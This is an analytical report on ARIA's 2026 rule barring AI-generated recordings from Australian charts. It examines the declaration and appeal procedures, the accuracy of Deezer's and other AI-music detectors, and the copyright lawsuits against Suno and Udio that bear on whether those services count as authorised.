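News coverage has tended to make the human-made condition sound narrower than it is. ARIA announced that "wholly AI-generated tracks" will be ineligible, and the Associated Press repeated the phrase. A record with a generated lead vocal and a live band is also ineligible, even though it is only partly AI-generated. SBS News' *'Get it out': ARIA to ban AI-generated music from Australian charts* (2026) is closer to the clause in saying that songs must be "substantially human-made" to qualify.

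The labelling condition is harder to interpret because the main industry standard is voluntary. In its FAQs, ARIA supports the standard but says an accurate declaration to ARIA is what matters for the charts. An artist who declares an AI choir to ARIA but doesn't label it on Spotify would therefore probably be safe, although the clause alone suggests otherwise.

### Between "minor" and "primary"

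ARIA's FAQs sort recordings into three groups. AI-generated recordings are ineligible, and AI-assisted recordings are eligible if they meet the other conditions. The third group is recordings whose AI use is too slight to matter. IFPI did not publish a list of such uses, but ARIA did, and it includes AI mastering, splitting a recording into its separate parts, AI drum machines, short AI samples in the background and effects such as reverb.

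These definitions leave a gap between AI-assisted and AI-generated recordings. ARIA describes an AI-assisted recording as one made "almost entirely by humans", with AI used "in a minor way". IFPI's definition of the same label requires only that people "substantially" created the recording. Suppose a singer and a guitarist record a song and add generated strings, keyboards and percussion that make up a third of what listeners hear. AI did not produce the primary portion, so the recording is not AI-generated, but people did not make it almost entirely either. ARIA's fallback test is whether human creative input is "the primary driver of the work", which would probably let this song onto the charts. ARIA admits that it expects this kind of assessment "to get harder before it gets easier".

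ARIA also addresses voice conversion, which IFPI left open. It counts a recording as AI-assisted if a tool "materially changed a human performance", and gives voice-to-voice tools as an example. If Harrison Walker sang the vocal that was altered for the first version of "I Run", as he says he did, it might therefore have met the human-made condition in Australia. A dispute over Jorja Smith's rights could still have kept the song out.

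### No test for authorised services

ARIA did not adopt IFPI's condition that the AI services used to make a recording be authorised. ARIA says in its FAQs that licensing between the big music companies and AI companies is still developing, and that it will revisit the question as the position becomes clearer. Clause 7.9 also leaves out IFPI's condition about the AI service's own terms of use. A singer who adds backing vocals from an unlicensed service can chart in Australia with a recording that IFPI's text would exclude from the charts in Brazil.

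Any report that says a track made with AI must use a licensed service to enter the Australian charts is therefore wrong, but ARIA encouraged the mistake. In its announcement, ARIA said it was applying IFPI's global principles, and its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, criticised charts that reward "unlicensed AI output". ARIA explained only in its FAQs that it does not check for a licence.

The omission is also only partial, because the Code still requires titles to comply with copyright law. Companies and artists that submit titles must act "honestly and lawfully, including in relation to copyright", and the general test in clause 7.9 covers the creation of a recording as well as its release. If a court ruled that an AI company broke the law by training its model on recordings without permission, a record label could argue that every song made with that model was unlawfully created and that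 ARIA should remove them all. An artist could answer that the company did the copying before the song existed, and that the song itself copies nothing.

The artist's reading fits the FAQs better, because the label's reading would bring back the test that ARIA set aside. Under the artist's reading, the copyright condition concerns the recording itself, for example whether it contains part of someone else's recording or whether a cover has the necessary licence for the song. But the clause's wording would support either argument, and after such a judgment ARIA could start excluding the service's songs without amending the Code.

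### Declarations and evidence

Everyone who submits a release for the charts now has to answer a question about generative AI, and ARIA says it works from that answer. ARIA does not mention using a detector. If someone raises a "credible concern", ARIA contacts the rights holder, explains the concern and lets them send evidence before it decides. IFPI's text requires none of these steps.

The evidence could include studio session files, early takes or the unaltered vocal. An artist who refuses to supply any risks exclusion, because another part of the Code lets ARIA exclude a title if its supplier does not help to check its eligibility. ARIA could also use this rule against anonymous acts such as Breaking Rust. It could exclude "Walk My Walk" without proving that a machine sang it if the supplier gave no useful reply when asked how the song was made.

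The penalties for lying are also heavier than under IFPI's principles, which provide only for exclusion. Besides taking back awards, ARIA can correct charts it has already published. A false declaration could also breach the supplier's duties to avoid misleading conduct and to take reasonable care that its information is accurate. ARIA decides on the balance of probability whether a breach has occurred. Its Chart & Marketing Committee can then suspend the supplier's requests to have titles tracked. For serious or repeated breaches, the committee can bar the supplier from the charts until the supplier shows that it is "fit and proper" to return.

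This penalty would hurt a distributor with hundreds of artists, so the distributor would have a reason to question a doubtful declaration before passing it on. The penalty would have little effect on someone who uploads one song under an invented name and doesn't plan to release another.

### How an appeal works

An artist or label that disagrees with ARIA's assessment can take the case to the Chart & Marketing Committee, which consists of senior executives from ARIA's member companies. The Code sets out the steps:

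1. An ARIA executive from outside the charts department collects both sides' positions and adds a recommendation, if possible with questions that the committee can answer yes or no.
2. Committee members have up to 48 hours to respond. A majority decides, and a member who does not respond counts as accepting the recommendation.
3. The committee's decision goes to the ARIA board as a recommendation, and the board makes the final decision by majority vote.

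Counting silence as agreement gives the executive who writes the recommendation a lot of influence. If five members of a nine-person committee missed the deadline, the recommendation would have a majority even if the other four had studied the evidence and disagreed.

The conflict-of-interest rules also don't cover competitors. A committee member cannot vote on a dispute that their own employer brought, and a board member cannot take part if their company is affiliated with the record. But when a song leaves the chart, every song below it moves up a place, so an executive can vote to exclude an independent artist's record and benefit from the result. ARIA tells worried independents that their representatives also sit on the board. That helps, but requiring the owners of neighbouring chart entries to stand aside would help more.

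The length of the process may matter more than the votes. The 48-hour limit applies only to the committee's response, and the Code sets no deadline for the whole process beyond "as soon as reasonably possible". ARIA promises to republish a chart to correct its own significant errors, but it is obliged to do so only if someone reports the error by midday on the day after publication. Because charts come out weekly, an artist who wins after a month could find that the song's best weeks have passed.

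ARIA keeps disputes and decisions confidential, does not comment on individual recordings and will not publish a list of excluded recordings. This protects artists wrongly accused of using AI. But ARIA also says in the FAQs that any process for removing a recording must be "transparent, evidence-based and applied consistently", and outsiders cannot check its consistency without seeing the decisions. Other artists cannot learn from the decisions either, which matters especially when a recording's use of AI falls between "minor" and "primary".

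### Albums and new versions

ARIA judges albums track by track, and an ineligible track does not count towards the album. Excluding a track can have little effect on the album's streaming total, because ARIA already limits the influence of hits. It takes the album's ten most-streamed tracks, reduces the top two to the average of the other eight, then averages all ten.

Suppose an album has one AI-generated hit worth 10,000 track sales in streams, a second song worth 2,000, eight worth 1,000 each and an eleventh worth 600. With the hit included, the album's score is

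(1,000 + 1,000 + 8 × 1,000) ÷ 10 = 1,000

If ARIA removes the hit, the eleventh song joins the top ten. The eight tracks below the new top two then total 7,600, an average of 950, and the score is

(950 + 950 + 7,600) ÷ 10 = 950

The album loses only 5% of its streaming score, even though the ineligible track is by far its biggest song. When listeners who came for the hit also stream the other songs, those streams still count toward the album's chart position. The treatment of sales is less clear. Someone who buys an album on vinyl buys every track at once, and ARIA has not explained whether the purchase counts in full if one track is ineligible.

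An artist can also replace the AI-generated parts with human performances and submit the result. ARIA treats this as a new recording, so the artist loses the earlier version's weeks on the chart and any progress towards a gold or platinum award. This is stricter than the normal treatment of a remix or duet version, which can add its streams to those of the original single. The rule would not have stopped HAVEN, because the version of "I Run" with Kaitlin Aragon depended on the first version's audience rather than its chart history.

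### Would the rule exclude Fawaz?

Fawaz's own Spotify credits are the best evidence that the record is ineligible, because he credited AI with the lead vocal and the drums. A recording is ineligible if its lead vocal or a key instrumental part is AI-generated, and the drums are arguably a key part of a house track.

His video suggests he could defend the record as AI-assisted, which would let it stay on the chart. If he sang "Like a Prayer" himself and Suno transformed the recording, he could argue that AI "materially changed a human performance", which ARIA accepts. He could add that ARIA lists AI drum machines among the uses that don't matter.

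The defence has several weaknesses. Spotify's AI credits are meant for roles that AI performed completely, so an "AI vocals" credit implies that no human vocal performance remains, unless Fawaz misunderstood the form. An AI drum machine that plays patterns a producer has programmed is also different from a service that generates the whole drum part. And even if each use of AI were acceptable alone, ARIA requires an AI-assisted recording to be almost entirely human. A dance cover with AI vocals and drums would probably not meet that requirement, since someone else wrote the song and Fawaz could have performed little of the recording. ARIA would more likely exclude the track, but it would need to ask him how he made the vocal.

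ARIA would have to start that conversation itself, because the declaration is compulsory for new submissions and the cover had been on the charts for months before ARIA introduced the question. The ABC's investigation and the Spotify credits would easily amount to a credible concern.

ARIA is unlikely to announce its decision because of its policy of silence, and no public ruling, appeal or protest by Fawaz is easy to find. The weekly charts from 31 August onwards cannot show on their own what ARIA decided, because a song can disappear from a chart if ARIA excluded it, if its supplier withdrew it, which the Code allows at any time, or if people stopped playing it. The cover's earlier record of a No. 2 peak and 16 weeks should stand, since ARIA says the new criteria apply only to charts dated from 31 August.

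### Measuring listening or honouring artists

The most obvious objection to the rule is that a chart should report what people play. ARIA addresses this in its FAQs, saying that its charts are about "celebrating the success and recording the consumption of human music". It argues that popularity still determines the order and that only the definition of what can enter has changed.

The Code gives the charts a different purpose. Its first clause says that they exist "to accurately report on music consumption in Australia", and a later one says that they rank "the popularity of recorded music". Neither clause mentions whether the music must be made by humans. Fawaz's 38 million Spotify streams were consumption of recorded music, and no one has shown that they were fake. If ARIA had removed his record from the chart of 24 August, "Think About Us" by Sonny Fodera, D.O.D and Poppy Baskcomb would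 have moved up from No. 5 to No. 4 without being played any more. ARIA can argue that such a change protects the charts' reputation, but not that it makes them more accurate.

A better argument for ARIA is that many of its charts already depend on who made the music. The chart on which Fawaz peaked at No. 2 excludes foreign artists, however popular, and requires at least half of a band's members to qualify as Australian. Nobody calls that chart inaccurate, but readers can see the restriction in its title, whereas they can't tell from the name "Singles Chart" that it leaves out AI-generated songs.

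ARIA could give AI-generated songs a separate chart, as it does for older albums. An album normally leaves the main chart two years after its debut, even if people still play it, but it can then enter a chart called On Replay. AI-generated songs have no such chart, and ARIA doesn't seem inclined to create one, since it says in its FAQs that it is "not interested in promoting or celebrating" music without human artistry. That reason conflicts with ARIA's statement in the same FAQs that a chart position "has never been an endorsement", which implies that listing an AI-generated song would not celebrate it.

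How much the lost information matters depends partly on what the public wants. *The Creation Of AI-Generated Music Isn't The Biggest Problem* (Jenke, 2026) argued in July that most people did not appear to care whether the song dominating Australian radio was AI-generated. The cover's success is poor evidence of that, because most of those 38 million streams came before Fawaz added the credits, and radio listeners never see credits. Most of the streaming users in Deezer's survey wanted fully AI-made tracks kept out of the major charts, though many listeners may want this and still enjoy such songs.

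The rule does not affect royalties, airplay or what streaming services carry. In *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*, Barnett (2026) criticises the services for continuing to profit from AI-generated tracks. Each AI hit that stays popular on Spotify therefore widens the gap between what Australians play and what ARIA's chart reports. ARIA is entitled to publish a chart of human music, and a majority may want one, but if it does, it should change the first clause of its Code to say so.

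## Deezer's detector and the problem of telling AI music apart

Besides relying on declarations, a chart compiler can run a song through a detector, as Billboard has done with Deezer's. Detectors are good at recognising tracks that a familiar AI service made from start to finish. They are much less reliable at finding a generated voice in an otherwise human recording. They also cannot establish whether people were the main creators, which "substantially human made" requires a compiler to judge.

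Deezer's head of research told TechRadar that the company deployed the first version of its detector in September 2023. Deezer now licenses the detector to others, including the French royalty society Sacem. In June 2026 it also released a free tool that checks playlists on about 20 streaming services for AI music (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*).

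### Training on human music and AI copies

To build a detector, researchers train software on recordings whose origin they know until it can tell the human ones from the AI ones. They must choose the examples carefully, because if the human recordings were mostly classical and the AI recordings mostly pop, the software might only learn to recognise classical music.

Deezer's researchers avoided this by making AI copies of human recordings. Many music generators first produce a compressed code, then turn it into sound with a component called a decoder. For *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin compressed 25,000 tracks from an open music archive and rebuilt each one in nine ways with such decoders. A copy had the same tune, performance and file quality as its original, so the software could tell them apart only by the traces the decoder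 left.

The detector correctly classified 99.8% of the tracks that the researchers had held back from training, and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the human-made ones. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 short excerpts from MusicGen, a complete music generator, although it had trained only on copies.

### The traces in the sound

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by the same three researchers and a colleague, explains where the traces come from. A decoder has to turn a few values per second of music into tens of thousands. A common method is to insert zeros between the values and then smooth the result. Inserting zeros repeats the sound's spectrum (its energy at each frequency) at regular intervals, and the smoothing is too crude to remove the repeats, which remain as small, evenly spaced peaks.

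A step that multiplies the number of values by 8 leaves 5 peaks, and further steps copy the peaks already there. EnCodec, a widely used decoder, has four steps, which multiply the values by 8, 5, 4 and 2. The number of peaks is therefore

(8 × 5 × 4 × 2) ÷ 2 + 1 = 161

The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music used to train it. The researchers trained one decoder four times, on three different music collections, and the peaks appeared in the same places each time. Tracks from an AI company that licensed all its training music could therefore contain the same peaks as tracks from one that licensed none, so a chart compiler can't use this kind of detector to determine whether a service was authorised.

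Deezer's published method turns a recording into a verdict in five steps:

1. Average the spectrum over the whole track. The notes keep changing and blur together, while the decoder's peaks stay in place.
2. Subtract the background level around each frequency, so that only the peaks remain.
3. Keep the range from 5,000 to 16,000 hertz, which contains little of the melody.
4. Multiply the height of the spectrum at each frequency (x) by a weight learned in training (w), add the results to a constant (b), and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1.
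5. Flag the track if the score is above a chosen threshold.

The formula for the score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

A higher threshold protects more human artists but misses more AI tracks. Afchar and colleagues warn against reading a detector's score as a "percentage of AI content". The score is also not a reliable probability unless someone has checked it against known cases. The scores of 60% to 90% that detectors gave Breaking Rust's song may therefore be a poorer guide to the chance of error than they appear.

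### How accurate the method is

In Deezer's own tests, the method wrongly flagged 0.03% of human-made tracks and caught every song from Suno v3.5. It caught only 39.8% of songs from a version of Udio it had not been trained on.

Outside researchers found more errors. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on 361,166 tracks, including music from ten generators. Deezer's public method was 97.6% accurate when human and AI tracks counted equally. But it wrongly flagged 5.6%, or about 490, of 8,672 unfamiliar human tracks that were all uploaded before 2010, before such generators existed. The next-best research detector flagged about 20% of them. The test probably put Deezer's method at a disadvantage, because the method averages a long recording and the detectors received ten-second excerpts.

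The result also depends heavily on which human music a tester picks. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) set the threshold so that Deezer's public detector flagged no more than 5% of a small sample of human tracks. The detector then flagged 7% of new human tracks overall, with rates of 2% for one source and 21% for a few dozen deliberately difficult recordings from the web. It caught 97% of the Suno tracks but only 33% of those from a mixed group of other generators. Oh's own detector came first in this test, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

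Oh also points out that the public code is not the tool Deezer runs on its service, although Liu and colleagues write that Deezer has deployed the code's method. The outside tests therefore show weaknesses in the method, but not the error rate of the tool Billboard used. A published false-alarm rate for that tool is hard to find.

Other companies' detectors can be much worse. Liu and colleagues also tested two commercial products on a smaller sample. Ircam Amplify missed 29% of AI tracks, while Resemble AI, better known for detecting fake speech, flagged 71% of human tracks as AI.

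High scores can also come from a flaw in the test. *Fusion Segment Transformer* (2026) warns that researchers using a popular collection of Suno and Udio songs have to convert the human tracks to a different format, and that software may learn to recognise the conversion. Before buying a detector, a chart compiler should test it on songs from its own charts whose history it knows.

### Altered files and new generators

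Processing the audio makes detection less accurate. When Afchar and colleagues re-encoded their test tracks at low quality, their detector's accuracy dropped from 99.8% to between 58% and 74%, depending on the format. Changing the pitch lowered it to 67%. Nearly all the new errors were AI tracks classified as human, while at least 99.3% of human tracks were still classified correctly. The detector apparently classifies a track as human whenever it finds no trace of a decoder it knows, so a "human" result is weak evidence that people made the song.

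The later method handles compression better but is no better with changes of pitch or tempo. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it missed 8% to 12% of AI tracks after ordinary compression and 94% after changes of pitch or tempo. *The AI music arms race* (2025) reports that a routine format conversion was enough to fool a commercial detector. People often make such changes for innocent reasons, such as fitting a song to a video, so a missed track doesn't imply that anyone tried to hide it.

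Deezer has worked on this weakness with students in Lyon. Playing a recording at α times its normal speed multiplies every frequency by α, which spreads the peaks out or squeezes them together. On a logarithmic scale, however, the whole pattern only slides sideways:

log(αf) = log f + log α

Dugelay, Barand and colleagues therefore slide a template of the peaks along this scale until it fits (*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, 2026). On songs from Suno v5 at altered speeds, their detector scored 0.99 on a measure that combines missed tracks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The earlier method scored 0.68. The new method helps less with changes of pitch, and it must still be retrained for each unfamiliar generator.

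New music generators appear often. *IncrementDET* (2026), a study of detectors that people can extend to cover new generators, lists models released from June 2023 to April 2026. Afchar and colleagues compare updating a detector to updating antivirus software. A song made with a new model could enter a chart before anyone has updated the detector.

AI music is also harder to detect on the radio. *AI-generated music detection in broadcast monitoring* (2026) reports that existing detectors fail on short excerpts with people talking over them. Airplay chart compilers would do better to test the original recording than the broadcast audio.

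### An AI vocal in a human recording

In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026), Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at Deezer tested whether a detector could recognise a generated vocal in an otherwise human recording. They separated 150 songs into vocals and backing, passed one part through a decoder to imitate AI-generated audio, and mixed the two parts back together.

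At the normal balance, an ordinary detector classed 55% of the mixes with an AI vocal as fully AI-generated, and 99% of those with AI backing. When the researchers turned the AI vocal down, it classed as few as 12% of the AI-vocal mixes that way, probably because drums and cymbals fill the high frequencies that the detector measures, while a voice has less energy there. The detector is therefore weakest on vocals, the part of a recording that matters most under the industry's definition. It would also flag almost every recording of a real singer with AI backing as fully AI-generated.

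To work out which part of a song was AI-generated, the researchers scored the intact mix in two-second pieces and estimated how loud the voice was in each. If the score rises when the singer comes in and falls when she stops, the voice is probably the generated part. This worked better than separating the voice from the backing with software and testing each part, because traces of the AI backing leaked into the separated voice and the detector flagged 95% of the real singers.

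That method still wrongly flagged 26% of real vocals over AI backing. The true error rate may be higher, because the software that estimated the loudness of the voice had trained on the same songs. The mixes were also simulated. *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026) notes that no public collection of part-human, part-AI music from commercial services exists, so its tests use similar simulations. A chart compiler could use such a tool to decide which artists to contact, but with this error rate it would be unfair to exclude a singer based on the result.

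### Measuring how much of a song is AI

In *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) in Barcelona trained software to estimate how much of a track's sound energy came from AI, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. They made 21,212 mixes from 240 songs, with AI versions of different instruments. The software's average error on new songs was about eight percentage points. An ordinary detector typically gave scores near 0.05 when AI supplied less than half the energy, so a record that was 40% AI by this measure could easily pass as human.

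A percentage looks like what a compiler needs to judge "substantially human made", but sound energy is a poor measure of creative work. Energy grows with the square of a sound's strength. If a generated lead vocal is half as strong as the human backing, its share is

0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

AI would account for only 20% of the record's audio energy, but the record would still count as "AI-generated" under the industry's definition. A loud AI drum machine, which ARIA permits, could easily account for more than 20%.

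Decoder traces also don't show how much a person contributed. If Fawaz sang into Suno and got back a different voice, the result could contain the same traces as a vocal made from a typed prompt. Oh says *ArtifactBench* cannot establish authorship or whether a partly AI-assisted production should count as synthetic.

Many listeners seem to care about the difference. Wendel reports that in Deezer's November 2026 survey, 54% of respondents found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI in producing, mixing or mastering.

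### False alarms on a streaming service and on a chart

Even a small error rate affects many artists when a service checks everything it receives. Since Deezer's 90,000 AI tracks a day are more than half of its uploads, as BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* reports, the human tracks must number somewhat below 90,000. Using 90,000 as a round figure, the false alarms would be:

| Share of human tracks wrongly flagged | Out of 90,000 uploads a day | Out of 100 songs on a chart |
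|---|---|---|
| 5.6%, as in Liu and colleagues' test | 5,040 | 5 or 6 |
| 1% | 900 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 in every 100 charts |

If each track came from a different artist, a 1% false-positive rate would mean 900 wrongly accused people a day, too many for a streaming service to investigate individually. At 0.01%, it could review all nine by hand. A chart compiler can review every flagged song by hand even at the worst of these rates, because it has far fewer songs to check. Even 50 charts of 100 songs would contain at most 5,000 songs a week, many of them on several charts or left over from the week before.

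An individual flag is less trustworthy on a chart than on a streaming service. Suppose a detector catches 99% of AI songs and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If a service receives 90,000 of each, the detector would flag 89,100 AI songs and 900 human ones, so 99% of the flagged songs would be AI. On a chart with one AI song and 99 human ones, the same detector would flag, on average, 0.99 AI songs and 0.99 human ones, so half of the flagged songs would be human.

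In this example, a compiler that treated a flag as sufficient "reason to believe" would therefore be wrong about half the time. It could instead use the flag to decide whom to ask for evidence. Dugelay and colleagues recommend that detectors support human reviewers rather than trigger automatic penalties, and Rigaud and colleagues want artists to be able to contest the result.

### Whether people can hear the difference

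Reviewers would need more than listening alone to identify AI music. Deezer had Ipsos run an online listening test from 6 to 10 October 2025 with 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Ipsos used quotas to make each national sample proportional to the population. Participants heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% failed the test.

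Accounts of the task differ. Wendel writes in Deezer's announcement that participants had to decide whether each of the three tracks was fully AI-generated, while The Independent says they had to pick out the human song. Someone guessing would get all three tracks right one time in eight (12.5%), and would pick the human song one time in three. The actual success rate was 3%, well below both.

People guessing at random should have done better than that, so something about the clips probably misled them. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three clips were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Listeners may have mistaken an unfamiliar old recording for AI, or assumed that all three songs were human. "Don't know" answers, if the survey allowed them, would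 also have lowered the success rate.

The large sample makes the 97% figure precise for these three clips, but it provides little evidence about other songs. Deezer also failed anyone who made a single mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how often people misjudged an individual track. It also doesn't measure how well a professional producer would do with a whole song and good headphones. Mitch Thomas suspected Fawaz's record months before the AI credits appeared, partly because of odd sounds in it. An expert's suspicion can be a good reason to ask questions, but a chart compiler needs other evidence to answer them.

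### Session files and generation logs

A session file is the project that a musician's recording software saves, with its separate parts and edits. It is most convincing when it includes material the finished song doesn't need, such as abandoned takes, wrong notes and a singer talking between verses. Separate tracks alone prove much less, because AI services can generate a song one layer at a time, and a producer can load those layers into a session. Honest artists may have deleted their files or recorded everything in one live take, so a compiler should accept other evidence, such as a video of the recording or a demonstration by the singer.

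An AI company could hold more direct evidence. If it logs each generation, it could look up which account made a piece of audio, when, and from what prompt or uploaded recording. Matching a charting song to a logged output would establish that the service made the sound, even if a detector had missed it. The company could also check its account records for whether the user's plan allowed commercial release, which is relevant to the July principles' condition on the service's own terms.

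But the AI company controls the log, and the principles give a chart compiler no right to see it. A compiler could ask the artist to download their generation history, but an artist hiding AI use could leave out an account. If the artist ran an openly available model on their own computer, there may be no company log. A log also ends when the user exports the audio, so it can't show whether a singer later replaced the generated voice. Afchar and colleagues mention another option, watermarks, which are hidden marks that a service adds to its output, but warn that these are far from flawless.

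Session files can document what people did and generation logs what the AI service did, so they are most useful together. Fawaz's unaltered vocal take for "Like a Prayer" and Suno's record of what he uploaded could show whether he sang the song before the software changed his voice. ARIA would still have to decide whether that was enough human work.

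## Which AI music services count as authorised

Even if a generation log proves that a charting song came from Suno, a compiler applying IFPI's text still has to decide whether Suno is an authorised service. That decision affects most AI-made songs. *PRS for Music joins Koda's Suno lawsuit in Denmark* (Boles, 2026) reports that 94% of the tracks the streaming service Tidal marks as AI come from Suno. Warner, Universal and Sony all signed the July proposal, but Warner has a licensing deal with Suno while the other two are suing it.

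### The 2024 lawsuits and fair use

In June 2024 the three majors sued Suno in Boston and its rival Udio in New York, accusing both of copying recordings without permission to train their models. Sony Music Entertainment's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a second case against Udio in July, describes the copying in steps:

1. The AI company downloads a vast number of recordings, along with information about them.
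2. It removes unwanted material and converts the files to a standard format.
3. It makes further copies in a form that the model can process.
4. Training adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters until its output follows the patterns in the recordings.

The AI companies have admitted most of the facts. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, Suno said it had shown its program "tens of millions of instances of different kinds of recordings". Both companies conceded that these presumably included the labels' recordings. The dispute is about whether American law excuses the copying as fair use.

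A court decides that by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Suno relies on two Californian cases about books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges found AI training "transformative", meaning it served a new purpose. The labels answer that a generated song serves the same purpose as the recordings used in training and competes with them. In the Anthropic case, the judge relied on the fact that the chatbot's output did not resemble the books. That argument is harder to make for a service whose songs appear beside the originals on Spotify. But fully AI-made tracks draw a low share of streams, which helps Suno argue that they have replaced little human music so far.

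The labels also object to how the companies obtained the recordings. YouTube hides the address of each audio file with a periodically changing code called a rolling cipher. Sony accuses Udio of using a program called YT-DLP to get around the cipher, and argues that fair use is no defence to doing so. Universal and Sony added a similar claim against Suno in August. Suno admits that it obtained YouTube audio with YT-DLP, but disputes that the labels may sue over it. A court could therefore find the training lawful but the downloading unlawful. A chart compiler could not tell from IFPI's phrase "authorised and lawful" whether a service with that mixed result qualifies.

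### The American cases in December 2026

Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. Its experts compared Udio's training data with Audible Magic's database of audio fingerprints and found hundreds of thousands of recordings that belong to Sony or its affiliates. Sony asked to add more than 30,000 of them to its case, which covered 333 recordings. The judge refused on 29 June 2026, so Sony sued separately over 30,117.

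Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) describes the latest order, dated 1 December, which gives Udio until 18 December to hand over a sample of what users typed and what the service produced. The logs may help Sony argue that Udio's songs replace existing ones, since Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said in May that over 90% of users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song. The court has not ruled on infringement and has postponed its conferences without setting new dates.

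The Suno case has taken a similar course. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the labels filed a separate case on 18 September over 60,202 more recordings. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringed. The theoretical maximum in the original case, which covers 560 recordings, is

560 × $150,000 = $84 million

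and in the new one

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9.03 billion

On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the labels' second suit until the judge has ruled on fair use in the first. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), the two sides have until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could decide that question without a trial. A US ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027. With $9 billion at stake, both sides also have strong reasons to settle, which would leave the question without a court ruling.

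### Munich and Copenhagen

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". On 31 July 2026, the day after IFPI adopted the principles, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements: copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in the model, offering that model in Germany, and reproducing the songs in its output. Suno had argued that a model doesn't contain the works it trained on, but the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song in compressed form.

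The judges applied American law to the training done in the United States and rejected fair use. They also rejected the European exception for text and data mining, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The day before the judgment, Germany's chart had adopted a rule that accepts AI services whose training falls under a copyright exception. The judgment gives the chart's compiler good grounds to refuse songs from the models in the case, but it may not be final. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* notes that GEMA cannot yet enforce it. Suno has said that it disagrees and may appeal, according to Artisten's *Historic ruling against Suno for illegal use of music*.

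Suno also blamed GEMA's prompts for the outputs, according to CMS's account of the case. The court held the provider liable, not the user, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). Under the July principles, by contrast, the user loses a chart place when the provider has broken the law.

In Denmark, the songwriters' society Koda sued Suno in November 2025 over songs including Aqua's "Barbie Girl". The case is now before the Eastern High Court, which has not ruled. The British society PRS for Music joined Koda's side on 3 December 2026. B.T.'s *Oasis og Coldplay bliver del af dansk AI-søgsmål mod musiktjeneste* (2026) gives its membership as 190,000. The two societies commissioned a musicologist to compare a Suno track with a-ha's "Take On Me". They say the musicologist concluded that the track is a cover version or, failing that, plagiarism.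 The Canadian society SOCAN sued in September over 150 outputs.

These societies represent songwriters, while record labels own recordings. An AI company that trains on a recording generally copies the song too, so a licence from the label may not be enough.

### Who has licensed Suno and Udio

The majors' positions in early December 2026 were:

| Company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | Licensed, after settling in November 2025 | Licensed, after settling in late 2025 |
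| Universal | Suing in two cases | Licensed, after settling in late 2025 |
| Sony | Suing in two cases | Suing in two cases |

Sony had no deal with Suno or Udio in July, and none has become public since. Two other companies behind the July proposal, BMG and Believe, have licensed Suno, and Believe has also licensed Udio. Music Business Worldwide reports that Udio's other partners include Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the music publisher Kobalt. In September, Universal Music Group (2026) announced a licence for ElevenLabs, an AI audio company that had no earlier deal with a major label.

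In April, Believe was blocking Suno's music from distribution, but on 8 September it announced a licence, which Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) calls a reversal. No court had ruled in Suno's favour in the meantime, and the Munich court had ruled against it. If a chart compiler had relied on Believe's opinion of which services are legitimate, the same song could have been ineligible in August and eligible in September.

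Udio's licences don't show that it needed permission all along, as Sony claims they do, because a company may pay for a licence to end a lawsuit or gain access to artists. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, describes Suno's agreements as a way to build new products with the industry rather than to acquire training data.

### One Suno song, three readings of "authorised"

Suppose a singer wrote and sang a song in October 2026 and added strings generated by Suno's newest model, v6. She disclosed the AI use, followed Suno's terms, and her streams are real. Whether the song can chart under the July principles depends on what "authorised" means.

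A compiler could accept any service that no court has found unlawful. Her song would then qualify, because the Munich case concerned older models. This approach leaves the legal question to judges, but an American court is unlikely to rule on Suno's training until three years after the first lawsuits. A service that hides its training data well enough to avoid a lawsuit would also qualify. And a compiler in Brazil would have to decide whether a German judgment, still open to appeal, counts there. The approach also ignores the word "authorised" in "authorised and lawful". If Suno won on fair use, its earlier training would be lawful, but Universal and Sony would still not have authorised it.

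A compiler could instead require a licence from every major. That is easy to check, since the companies announce their deals. But the singer's song would fail, and so would every song made on Udio until Sony signs. Each major could keep all of a service's users off the charts by refusing a licence. The rule would also exclude a service that trained only on music it had commissioned itself, and it would not require licences from independent labels or songwriters.

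"Authorised" most naturally means that the owners of the material a service used have given permission. Brody says that Suno trained v6 from scratch and used no data from Universal or Sony. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), the training material was licensed music and "user data", Suno's term for records of which of two versions of a song a user preferred. If that is accurate, the singer has a good case.

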